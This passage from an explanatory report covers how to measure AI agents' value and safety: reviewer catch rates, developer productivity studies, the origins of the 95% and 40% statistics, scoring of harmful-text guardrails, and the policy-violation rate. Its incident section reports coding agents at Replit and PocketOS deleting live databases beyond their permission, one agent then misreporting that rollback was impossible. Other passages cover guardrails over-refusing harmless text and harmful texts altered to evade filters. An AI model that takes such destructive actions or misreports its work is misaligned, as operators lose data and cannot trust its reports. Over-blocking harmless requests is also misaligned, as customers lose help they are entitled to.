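In the memo example, every ten percentage points of reviewer catch rate are worth $160,000 a year. If the bank shortens each review from 90 minutes to 30, it saves $200,000 of analysts' time. But if the catch rate then falls from 70% to 50%, another 320 errors get through and cost $320,000. The bank would lose $120,000 overall, and it would miss this loss if it counted only the hours saved.

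Ali and colleagues propose measuring the catch rate by planting errors in the material reviewers see and counting how many the reviewers find. The bank could start with drafts that experts have already checked and insert the kinds of mistakes the system makes, such as a revenue figure from the wrong year. It would mix these drafts into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are, then remove any remaining planted errors before anyone relies on the memo.

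A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 81%. In the example, the difference between the two ends of that interval is worth almost $400,000 a year. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

The measured rate will probably be too high. Invented errors tend to be more obvious than real ones, and reviewers who suspect a test read more carefully. As a check, the bank can have two people review the same ordinary drafts independently. If the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 28 of those, the second reviewer's catch rate is about 70%. This estimate also tends to be too high, because both people are likely to miss the same subtle mistakes.

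The catch rate counts individual errors, so Ali and colleagues also define a false acceptance rate, the share of defective outputs that reviewers accept. A reviewer who notices one of three errors in a memo and sends it back has a poor catch rate but has not accepted a defective memo. The bank would want both numbers, because the analyst who fixes the memo may correct only the error the reviewer marked.

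Ali and colleagues did not measure the catch rate in their pilots, and they call it the least-studied quantity in the literature. They conjecture that it is below 70% for fluent drafts with citations and falls as errors become rarer. If they are right, the 70% in the memo example is optimistic, and a more accurate system would save less than its lower hallucination rate suggests.

Some indirect evidence fits this conjecture. Ali and colleagues cite a field experiment in which consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks but were less accurate on work that the model was bad at, presumably because they accepted some of its mistakes. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises technology buyers, warns, based on an analyst's judgement rather than a measurement, that human approval of agents' actions can deteriorate when people are rushed or tired.

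How much human review an agent needs is also hard to predict from its success rate. In *READY or Not* (2026), two agents had nearly identical success rates, but people had to review 39.2% of one agent's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

### Whether more activity produces more results

Many companies count activity, such as tickets closed or code written, instead of calculating the agent's value. Software development has the best data on how much this can mislead.

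Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with records of when each developer started using AI tools. They then compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, the combined increases were:

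| Measure | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions of the software for users) | 30% |

Lines of code rose far more than any of these, to about 17 times the previous level, while releases rose by 30%. A company that judged its developers' productivity by lines of code would have greatly overestimated how much more it was releasing to customers.

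Demirer and colleagues think that people are the bottleneck. In their model, the output of each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort, and their results imply that one is a poor substitute for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the example simple, one stage looks like this:

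$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

For example, A might be the amount of code waiting for review and H the hours reviewers have, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26% unless the company also finds more review hours.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own staff. A new internal tool already has intended users, so the gap between growth in releases and growth in use could be smaller there.

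He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

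AI was probably responsible for only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times. They also estimated the average increase at adoption using two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI. These gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. This is plausible, but developers chose how much to use the tools, and the most productive ones may have used them more.

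The number of pull requests was the company's official target, so developers had a reason to inflate it. They don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to do this, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes per developer both more than doubled. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, and they say their checks do not show the value of the added code.

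The study also reports that spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, only about 14 of a developer's 44 monthly pull requests were extra, and each of those cost around $61. Even $61 is cheap compared with a programmer's time, so the tools could easily pay for themselves if the extra code is useful.

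It leaves out the reviewers, though. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers can read carefully without commenting, so this doesn't measure how many errors they catch, but they probably catch a smaller share than before. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, although it misses errors that nobody has noticed yet.

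He and colleagues consider this company an unusually favorable case because it was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on token use. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A company with mostly old software is therefore likely to gain less. In some earlier trials that He and colleagues summarize, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but in another, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower.

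Customer support is closer to the refund agent's work. Ali and colleagues cite field evidence that AI helped support staff resolve 14% more issues per hour. They credit the figure to a paper about a software platform, but it probably comes from research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Demirer and colleagues list as the customer-support study. According to He and colleagues, less experienced workers gained the most. Resolving 14% more issues per hour means each issue takes about 12% less time, which would cut a six-minute refund by 44 seconds. This result is for staff working with an AI assistant, so it is weak evidence about an agent that handles most of the request itself. It does suggest that the shop should compare its agent with employees who have a good assistant, not only with employees who have no AI.

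### Where the 95% and 40% figures come from

People who argue that AI projects don't pay off often cite the statistic that 95% of corporate AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit and the prediction that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

The 95% figure comes from the report by Challapally and colleagues, published in July 2025 by NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one.

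The 95% covers every organisation outside that last 5%. As the podcast host Wiblin pointed out in February 2026, that includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded.

Even the estimate that a quarter of pilots succeeded is very uncertain. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. Three successes out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60%. Challapally and colleagues also say that sample sizes varied by category, so the 20% that ran a pilot and the 5% that succeeded may not come from the same group.

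The report is inconsistent about what the 5% achieved. It variously describes them as the organisations that get any return at all, the pilots that extract "millions in value", the tools that reach production, and the tools that users or executives credited with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that saved a company a little money would meet only some of these descriptions. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes a critic, Werbach, who read the report several times without finding support for the 95% claim and noted that an "unsuccessful" project under its definition could still have had some return. Wiblin adds that all four of the report's authors were developing or selling the kind of agent technology it recommends.

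People still cite the claim that 95% of organisations get nothing from AI. Ali and colleagues attribute it to a study of roughly 300 deployments, although Challapally and colleagues, who made the claim, say their adoption figures came from interviews. Ali and colleagues also cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 39% of organisations attributed some effect on earnings to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% claim.

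More recent surveys also found less extreme results. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations in late 2025, who reported that 28% of AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20% failed outright. The other half or so presumably fell in between. These are managers' opinions of their own projects, and they cover AI in general rather than just agents. But they come from a much larger sample, and they separate disappointing projects from failed ones. Another Gartner (2026) survey, of 1,303 people, found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in their strategy. About 11% of respondents didn't know what their function had spent on AI in 2025, so they are unlikely to have calculated a return.

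Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner didn't explain in the announcement how it arrived at that number. It cited a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the results it gave were about how much their organisations had invested in agents: 19% had invested significantly, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while the rest were waiting or unsure.

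The deadline is still more than a year away, so the forecast can't be judged yet. Checking it will require a count of agent projects and a rule for what counts as cancelling one, and the announcement provides neither. Many cancellations wouldn't necessarily be bad news, because a shop that spends $5,000 on a pilot, finds that the agent loses money and stops has made a good decision.

Gartner made a similar forecast in May 2026 that is easy to confuse with this one. It predicted that by 2027, 40% of *enterprises* will shut down autonomous agents or reduce their autonomy because of governance problems they discover only after an incident. A company with 20 agents that takes away one agent's power to issue refunds would count towards this 40%, even if the other 19 were saving it money.

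## How filters for harmful and toxic text are scored

An agent can pay the right refund and still insult the customer or tell her someone else's address. Companies use guardrails to stop such replies. A stricter guardrail blocks more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

### From a draft reply to a decision

Suppose the refund agent has drafted its reply about the cracked kettle. The harness first sends the draft to the guardrail, often with the rest of the conversation. The guardrail is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. It scores the draft on each category of content the company forbids. If any score reaches a threshold, the harness blocks the reply, has a model rewrite it, or passes the case to an employee. Otherwise, the harness sends the reply to the customer.

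*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the AI company Reflection that reads a request or reply once and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default, it flags the text if any score is at least 0.5. Reflection built it to pick out logged conversations for review, but a guardrail on live replies can score text in the same way. This classifier learned its categories in training. Some other guardrails read the deploying company's policy along with each text, so that company can change the rules without retraining the guardrail, but each check takes more computing.

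Products that filter harmful text score it on different scales. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asian languages, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor whole numbers from 0 to 3, and OpenAI's moderation service any value between 0 and 1. A company that switches products therefore has to choose its threshold again, and a scale with four values allows few thresholds. Even on a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean a 50% chance of harm.

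### Toxicity and other harms

Toxicity is roughly abusive or insulting language. The most widely used definition, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, covers comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make others leave the conversation. Hate speech is a narrower category that covers only attacks on people for characteristics such as their religion or ethnicity.

Most companies also want to stop text that is harmful for other reasons:

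| Harm | Example from the kettle shop | What the guardrail needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | The reply calls the customer an idiot | The text and the conversation |
| Dangerous instructions | The reply tells her to keep using a kettle with a damaged cord | What is physically dangerous |
| Leaked personal data | The reply includes another customer's address | Whose address it is |
| Off-policy advice | The reply promises a refund after 60 days | The shop's refund policy |

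A reply can be harmful without being toxic. A polite reply that includes someone else's address would get a low toxicity score, so a company can't rely on a toxicity filter alone. The agent's tool calls need separate checks because checks on text don't cover them.

### Perspective and early toxicity scores

In 2017, Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free, fast toxicity filter that scored text from 0 to 1. News sites used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it to test language models. One such test, RealToxicityPrompts from 2020, gave models the beginnings of sentences and used Perspective to score their continuations.

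Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API and described several problems. The tool scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Jigsaw also retrained it without giving users a version number. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the text was the same. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark.

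Perspective still works in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Its replacements can have the same versioning problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free moderation service has an option that always uses the latest model, so scores may change without warning. A company can detect such changes by rescoring a fixed set of texts every month.

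### Recall, false positive rate, precision and F1

To score a guardrail, a team runs it on texts that people or models have already labelled harmful or harmless. Three rates describe the result:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful texts blocked}}{\text{all harmful texts}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless texts blocked}}{\text{all harmless texts}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful texts blocked}}{\text{all texts blocked}}$$

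Some papers report the miss rate, or false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. Many also combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. But precision and F1 depend on how much of the text is harmful, which makes them easy to misread.

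### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose the agent writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. The guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Sent | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The guardrail blocks 20,880 replies, of which only 900 (4.3%) are harmful. Another 100 harmful replies reach customers. Most of the blocked replies are harmless because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, even though the guardrail is 45 times as likely to block a harmful reply as a harmless one.

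On a test set where half the texts are harmful, the same guardrail would have a precision of 97.8% and an F1 of 93.8%. On the shop's replies, its F1 is 8.2%. Recall and false positive rate don't depend on the share of harmful text, provided that the texts themselves are similar. A company should therefore ask vendors for these two rates and work out the precision for its own traffic:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

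Here π is the share of replies that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate.

The number of blocked replies is also a poor measure of safety. If the number of harmful replies doubled to 2,000, blocks would rise by only 4%, to 21,760. A rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 2.1% would add slightly more blocks than that. A program that blocked 20,880 replies at random would produce the same count as the guardrail but catch only about 21 harmful replies. To interpret the count, the shop has to read a sample of the blocked replies and a large sample of the sent ones, because only about one sent reply in 10,000 is harmful.

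A precision of 4.3% may still be acceptable. The guardrail makes about 22 wrong blocks for each harmful reply it catches, so it is worth having if a harmful reply costs more than about 22 times as much as a wrong block. If an employee takes over each wrongly blocked case at a cost of $3.00, the guardrail breaks even when a harmful reply costs about $67. A leaked address could easily cost the shop more than that, but a slightly rude sentence probably wouldn't.

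### Similar scores, different errors

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. Google's Gemma 2 9B classified 82.7% of the texts correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini 84.7%. Gemma missed fewer harmful texts (7.5% versus 24.9%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (27.2% versus 5.7%).

If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, as at the shop, Gemma would catch 174 more harmful replies per million replies than GPT-4.1 mini. It would also wrongly block about 215,000 more harmless ones, or over 1,200 for each extra harmful one caught, which very few harms would justify.

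Hu also ranks models by the total cost of their errors. If both kinds of error have the same cost and at most 5% of texts are harmful, OLMo 2 7B has the lowest total of the main models, even though it misses 54% of harmful texts. Under those assumptions, using no filter would give an even lower total. A company that uses this method should include "no filter" as an option and set a realistic cost for missing a harmful text.

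Guardrails with nearly the same F1 can also perform very differently when their thresholds change. On Reflection's own test, its classifier had an F1 of 88.8% on users' requests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 88.5%. Ovalle and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless requests. Reflection's classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones, and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising its threshold loses many correct flags along with the false ones. Reflection has an interest in this comparison, but a company can easily repeat it on its own labelled messages, which is how Reflection recommends choosing the threshold.

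Sending uncertain cases to employees works only if the guardrail's confidence is lower when it is wrong. To simulate human review, Hu removed the half of the texts on which each model was least confident. Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% on all texts to 8.4% on the rest, while OLMo's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%. No shop can review half of its replies, but the test shows which model would benefit more from a smaller number of reviews.

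### Results from two large comparisons

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight areas, including finance, law and human resources. They took more than 1,000 rules from official policies and had language models write texts that broke each rule, along with similar but harmless texts. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the study.

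Azure Content Safety caught at most 13% of harmful texts in any area, and almost none in finance, law or code. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught between 27% and 80%, depending on the area, and did best in cybersecurity. A filter can recognise most of the finance texts, since IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of them.

Some guardrails probably did badly because they do not cover the rules being tested. Google's ShieldGemma covers only sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, and its larger version caught 1% to 1.5% of harmful texts in finance and law. Azure's low recall may have the same cause. If so, it is weak evidence of how well Azure detects abuse. A bank that relied on Azure alone would still have missed nearly all the financial misconduct in this test. The results are from June 2025, so Microsoft and Amazon may have improved their products since.

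Recall can also be much lower when someone tries to get past the guardrail. Kang and colleagues took harmful texts that five strong guardrails had all caught and altered them to avoid detection. WildGuard then missed 20% of them, and Granite Guardian 5B missed 93%.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrails on user requests, model reasoning and final replies, in English and Chinese. The average F1 was 75.8% for requests, 66.3% for reasoning and 70.5% for replies. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the highest F1 on replies, at 86.1%. It missed 10.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless ones.

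About 45% of the replies in this test were harmful, so a program that blocked everything would have an F1 of 62%. Four of the 18 guardrails scored lower.

The table below gives the F1 scores of six guardrails that both teams tested. The 2025 columns come from Kang and colleagues, and the 2026 column comes from Wu and colleagues' tests on final replies.

| Guardrail | 2025: messaging | 2025: finance | 2025: cybersecurity | 2026: replies |
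| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.7 | 46.9 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 49.6 | 81.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7 | 1.9 | 51.3 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 69.9 |

WildGuard ranks first in three of the four columns and fourth in the remaining one, where Llama Guard 2 ranks first. ShieldGemma missed nearly all the harmful text in a 2025 finance test, but Wu and colleagues list it among the models that block too much. The two teams may have run it with different settings as well as on different texts.

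Kang and colleagues conclude that a smaller guardrail can beat a larger one, partly because Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B version (48.5% against 42.3%). This is weak evidence because the 1B model seems to have been close to guessing. In every area, its recall was 44% to 53% and its F1 was 46% to 52%, while tossing a coin for each text would give about 50% on both measures if half the test set were harmful. In the 2026 test, the 8B version did much better than the 1B version.

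Results vary just as much across other test sets. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026), Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 98.9% on HarmBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and 53.1% on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages. Part of this gap may come from the different shares of harmful text in the two sets, which affect F1. Recall doesn't depend on that share, but it also varies. On *Omni-UBench* (2026), which includes images and video, the average recall of 15 guardrails was 91% on one set of harmful items and 39% on another.

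A high score on a public test is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will work for the shop. The shop needs its own test set, with the kinds of harmful replies it wants to block and many ordinary replies.

### Harmless text that guardrails block

Over-refusal means blocking or refusing harmless requests. Both the guardrail and the agent's model can do this, and the customer can't tell which one rejected her request, so the shop should measure over-refusal for the whole configuration.

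Over-refusal often happens because harmless text resembles prohibited content. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an OpenAI guardrail treated a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. A kettle shop's filter might similarly block a customer's complaint that "it blew up and nearly killed me", which the shop needs to answer.

The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless texts are in the test. Kang and colleagues wrote theirs to resemble harmful ones, so a guardrail will probably wrongly flag fewer routine messages, such as those about delivery times. But even a much lower rate could be a problem. At the 14.8% that YuFeng-XGuard-8B had on replies, the shop would wrongly block about 147,000 of its million replies, and only one in 166 blocked replies would actually be harmful.

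Guardrails also make more errors on some people's writing. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and text by or about LGBTQ people. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also scored German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, compared with 0.97 for the same insult in English. These filters seem to react to particular words and dialects without accounting for who is speaking to whom.

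For both requests and replies, 17 of the 18 guardrails that Wu and colleagues tested had a higher F1 in Chinese than in English. But the Chinese and English texts were different, so the Chinese ones may have been easier to classify or more often harmful.

An average can hide these differences. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers write in a dialect for which the guardrail wrongly blocks 12% of messages, and it wrongly blocks 1.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 2%. A shop that checks customers' messages should therefore measure this rate separately for each language and, where it can, each dialect.

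### Disagreement about what is harmful

All these rates measure the guardrail's decisions against labels, and people disagree about the labels. Reflection used a panel of models to label its training data and checked a sample against the majority vote of three human annotators. Ovalle and colleagues report that the panel agreed with the majority on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. They also removed about 16% of the items in ten public test sets because two models judged that the original label conflicted with Reflection's policy. Many of the removed labels are probably not mistakes, since companies can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful.

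Wu and colleagues took the majority vote of three models as the correct label and used human annotators only when the models gave no usable evidence. The scores therefore measure how closely a guardrail agrees with those models. One of the three was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, which could favour Alibaba's guardrails if the company's models tend to label the same things as harmful. Octopus, an Alibaba guardrail, had also been trained on the dataset that supplied the harmful requests.

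Labelling errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a reviewer reads all of the shop's million replies, finds all 1,000 harmful ones, and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. The reviewer has then marked 10,990 replies as harmful, of which 9,990 are harmless. The guardrail blocks 900 of the harmful replies and about 200 of the mislabelled ones, so its measured recall is 10% instead of 90%. To avoid this, the shop can have a second person check every reply that the first marks as harmful.

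Hartmann and colleagues argue that disagreement is useful information and that a toxicity score should reflect how many people would object to a text. This makes sense for insults, since people react to them differently, but less sense for leaked addresses, which the business can verify by looking them up.

### Added delay and cost

A guardrail has to finish its check before the customer sees the reply. Sai and colleagues timed three guardrails of the same size on the same type of chip. The last column is F1 averaged over tests on requests and replies:

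| Guardrail | Time per check | Tokens written per check | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, which answers directly | 0.11 seconds | 3.7 | 75.6% |
| CoLaGuard 8B, which reasons without writing | 0.34 seconds | 12.9 | 83.8% |
| GuardReasoner 8B, which writes out its reasoning | 4.41 seconds | 289.4 | 83.8% |

CoLaGuard is the researchers' own model. Checking both the customer's message and the reply with GuardReasoner would add almost nine seconds, a long wait in a chat.

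Guardrail scans are usually cheap to run, but wrong blocks can cost much more. In the refund bill from earlier, two scans cost 0.4 cents. If an employee handles each wrongly blocked refund at a cost of $3.00, a 2% false positive rate adds 6 cents per refund on average, 15 times the cost of the scans. A more expensive guardrail with fewer wrong blocks could easily save money.

### Blocking or rewriting

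When a guardrail blocks a reply, the customer still needs an answer. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested whether rewriting the blocked reply works better than generating a new one. Their company, Responsible AI Labs, sells such a system.

Four models answered questions in six fields, including health care, law and programming. The company's scorer rated 4,276 answers from 0 to 10, based on eight qualities such as safety, fairness and transparency. It gave 426 answers less than the pass mark of 7, and the researchers tried to repair each of these in three ways, with up to three attempts each. GPT-5.2 rated how useful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5:

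| Method | Reached the pass mark | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | – | 4.70 |
| The same model starts again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| The same model revises its answer using the scorer's feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| A separate safety-tuned model rewrites the answer using the feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate model repaired nearly all the answers but reduced their usefulness by 22.3%. When the original model revised its own answers, usefulness did not fall, but 169 answers still failed, and 21 of those got worse.

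These results provide little evidence about toxic or dangerous text, because only 0.9% of all answers fell short on safety. Far more fell short on transparency, accountability and inclusivity, for example by not citing sources. Of the 426 failures, 175 were programming answers. When Verma and colleagues left out those three qualities, starting again worked for 79.8% of answers and revising for 86.6%, so most of the advantage over simply trying again came from the separate model.

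The 96.9% is also hard to interpret because the same scorer gave the feedback and graded the result. The separate model may partly have learned what the scorer rates highly, and the study had no human graders to check this. The rewritten answers averaged 7.24, just above the pass mark.

The shop could handle each kind of harm differently, such as by deleting another customer's address, rewriting an insult, and referring dangerous instructions to an employee. A rewrite can introduce new errors, such as a wrong refund amount, so the shop should check the new text against the customer's records.

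Letting an agent retry after a blocked reply can increase the chance that harmful text reaches the customer. Suppose that, for one unusual request, every reply the agent writes is harmful, and the guardrail misses 10% of them. With a single attempt, a harmful reply has a 10% chance of reaching the customer. If the agent gets up to three more attempts after a block and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance rises to 34% (1 − 0.9^4). The real increase is probably smaller, because a guardrail that catches one version will often catch the next. The shop can avoid most of the added risk by allowing one retry and then passing the case to an employee.

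## Harm that text filters do not catch

An agent can reply politely while giving a wrong answer that someone relies on or making a harmful tool call. Both kinds of harm have happened in live systems.

### Wrong answers that people rely on

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied for a partial refund, but could not get it because the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

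Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It ruled that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

Measuring the hallucination rate would have caught this problem if the airline's bereavement travel page counted as a permitted source. The chatbot's reply linked to that page. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot used, so the case is evidence about who pays for a wrong automated answer, but not about how often language models give one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers that chatbots invent.

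New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check local rules, but it gave wrong answers about the law when two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and it could not give the correct minimum wage.

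*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city left the tool online after these findings. The city later added disclaimers, improved some answers and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would accept. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

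Measuring the chatbot's success rate on questions with clear reference answers, such as those about the minimum wage or the law on cash payments, would have revealed the problem before release. A disclaimer doesn't change this rate. Limiting which questions the chatbot answers can raise it, but the chatbot then helps fewer people, so the city would also have needed to report the share of questions it answered.

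### Tool calls that destroy data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change live systems, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. He recovered the data himself.

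According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The company started automatically separating test databases from live ones and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

A larger failure of the same kind happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups with a single call to Railway, its hosting provider. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and the call took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

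The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent found mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had come across, and the company had not realised that the token allowed deletions. PocketOS eventually recovered its data. Some of the details come from the agent's own account of its behaviour, which is weak evidence of why it acted.

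TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the volume held the backups as well as the live data. A company's tests should therefore cover the agent's access rights. PocketOS could have put a wrong password into a copy of its systems, run the agent many times and counted how often it deleted something.

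The robustness measure from earlier would not be enough here, because it counts a deleted database the same as a harmless failure.

### The policy-violation rate and severity

The policy-violation rate is the share of runs in which an agent breaks at least one of the company's rules:

$$\text{policy-violation rate} = \frac{\text{runs with at least one violation}}{\text{all runs}}$$

For the refund agent, the rules might be to verify the customer's identity before paying, to refund no more than the customer paid, and never to delete an order. An agent that does nothing breaks none of these rules, so the shop should read the rate of rule violations alongside the success rate. It should also count the forbidden calls that a guardrail blocked, because such calls would go through if the guardrail failed.

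The rate treats every violation as equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues therefore weight them by severity, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a run has several violations, only the worst one counts. They then compute:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - \text{policy-violation rate} \times \text{average severity of the violating runs}$$

Suppose one refund agent forgets the confirmation email in 40 of 1,000 runs, and another pays the wrong person in ten:

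| | Forgets emails | Pays the wrong person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-violation rate | 4% | 1% |
| Average severity | 0.25 | 1 |
| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Loss, at $0.50 per email and $80 per wrong payment | $20 | $800 |

The safety scores are equal because the weights count one serious violation the same as four minor ones. The shop would do better to estimate the loss from each kind of violation, as it did for other failures. Average severity is also misleading by itself. If a single agent made all 50 of these mistakes, its average severity would be 0.4. Fixing the email mistakes would raise the average to 1, even though the agent would have improved.

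Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench. A model judge searched the full trajectories for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and cases where the agent let a customer get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

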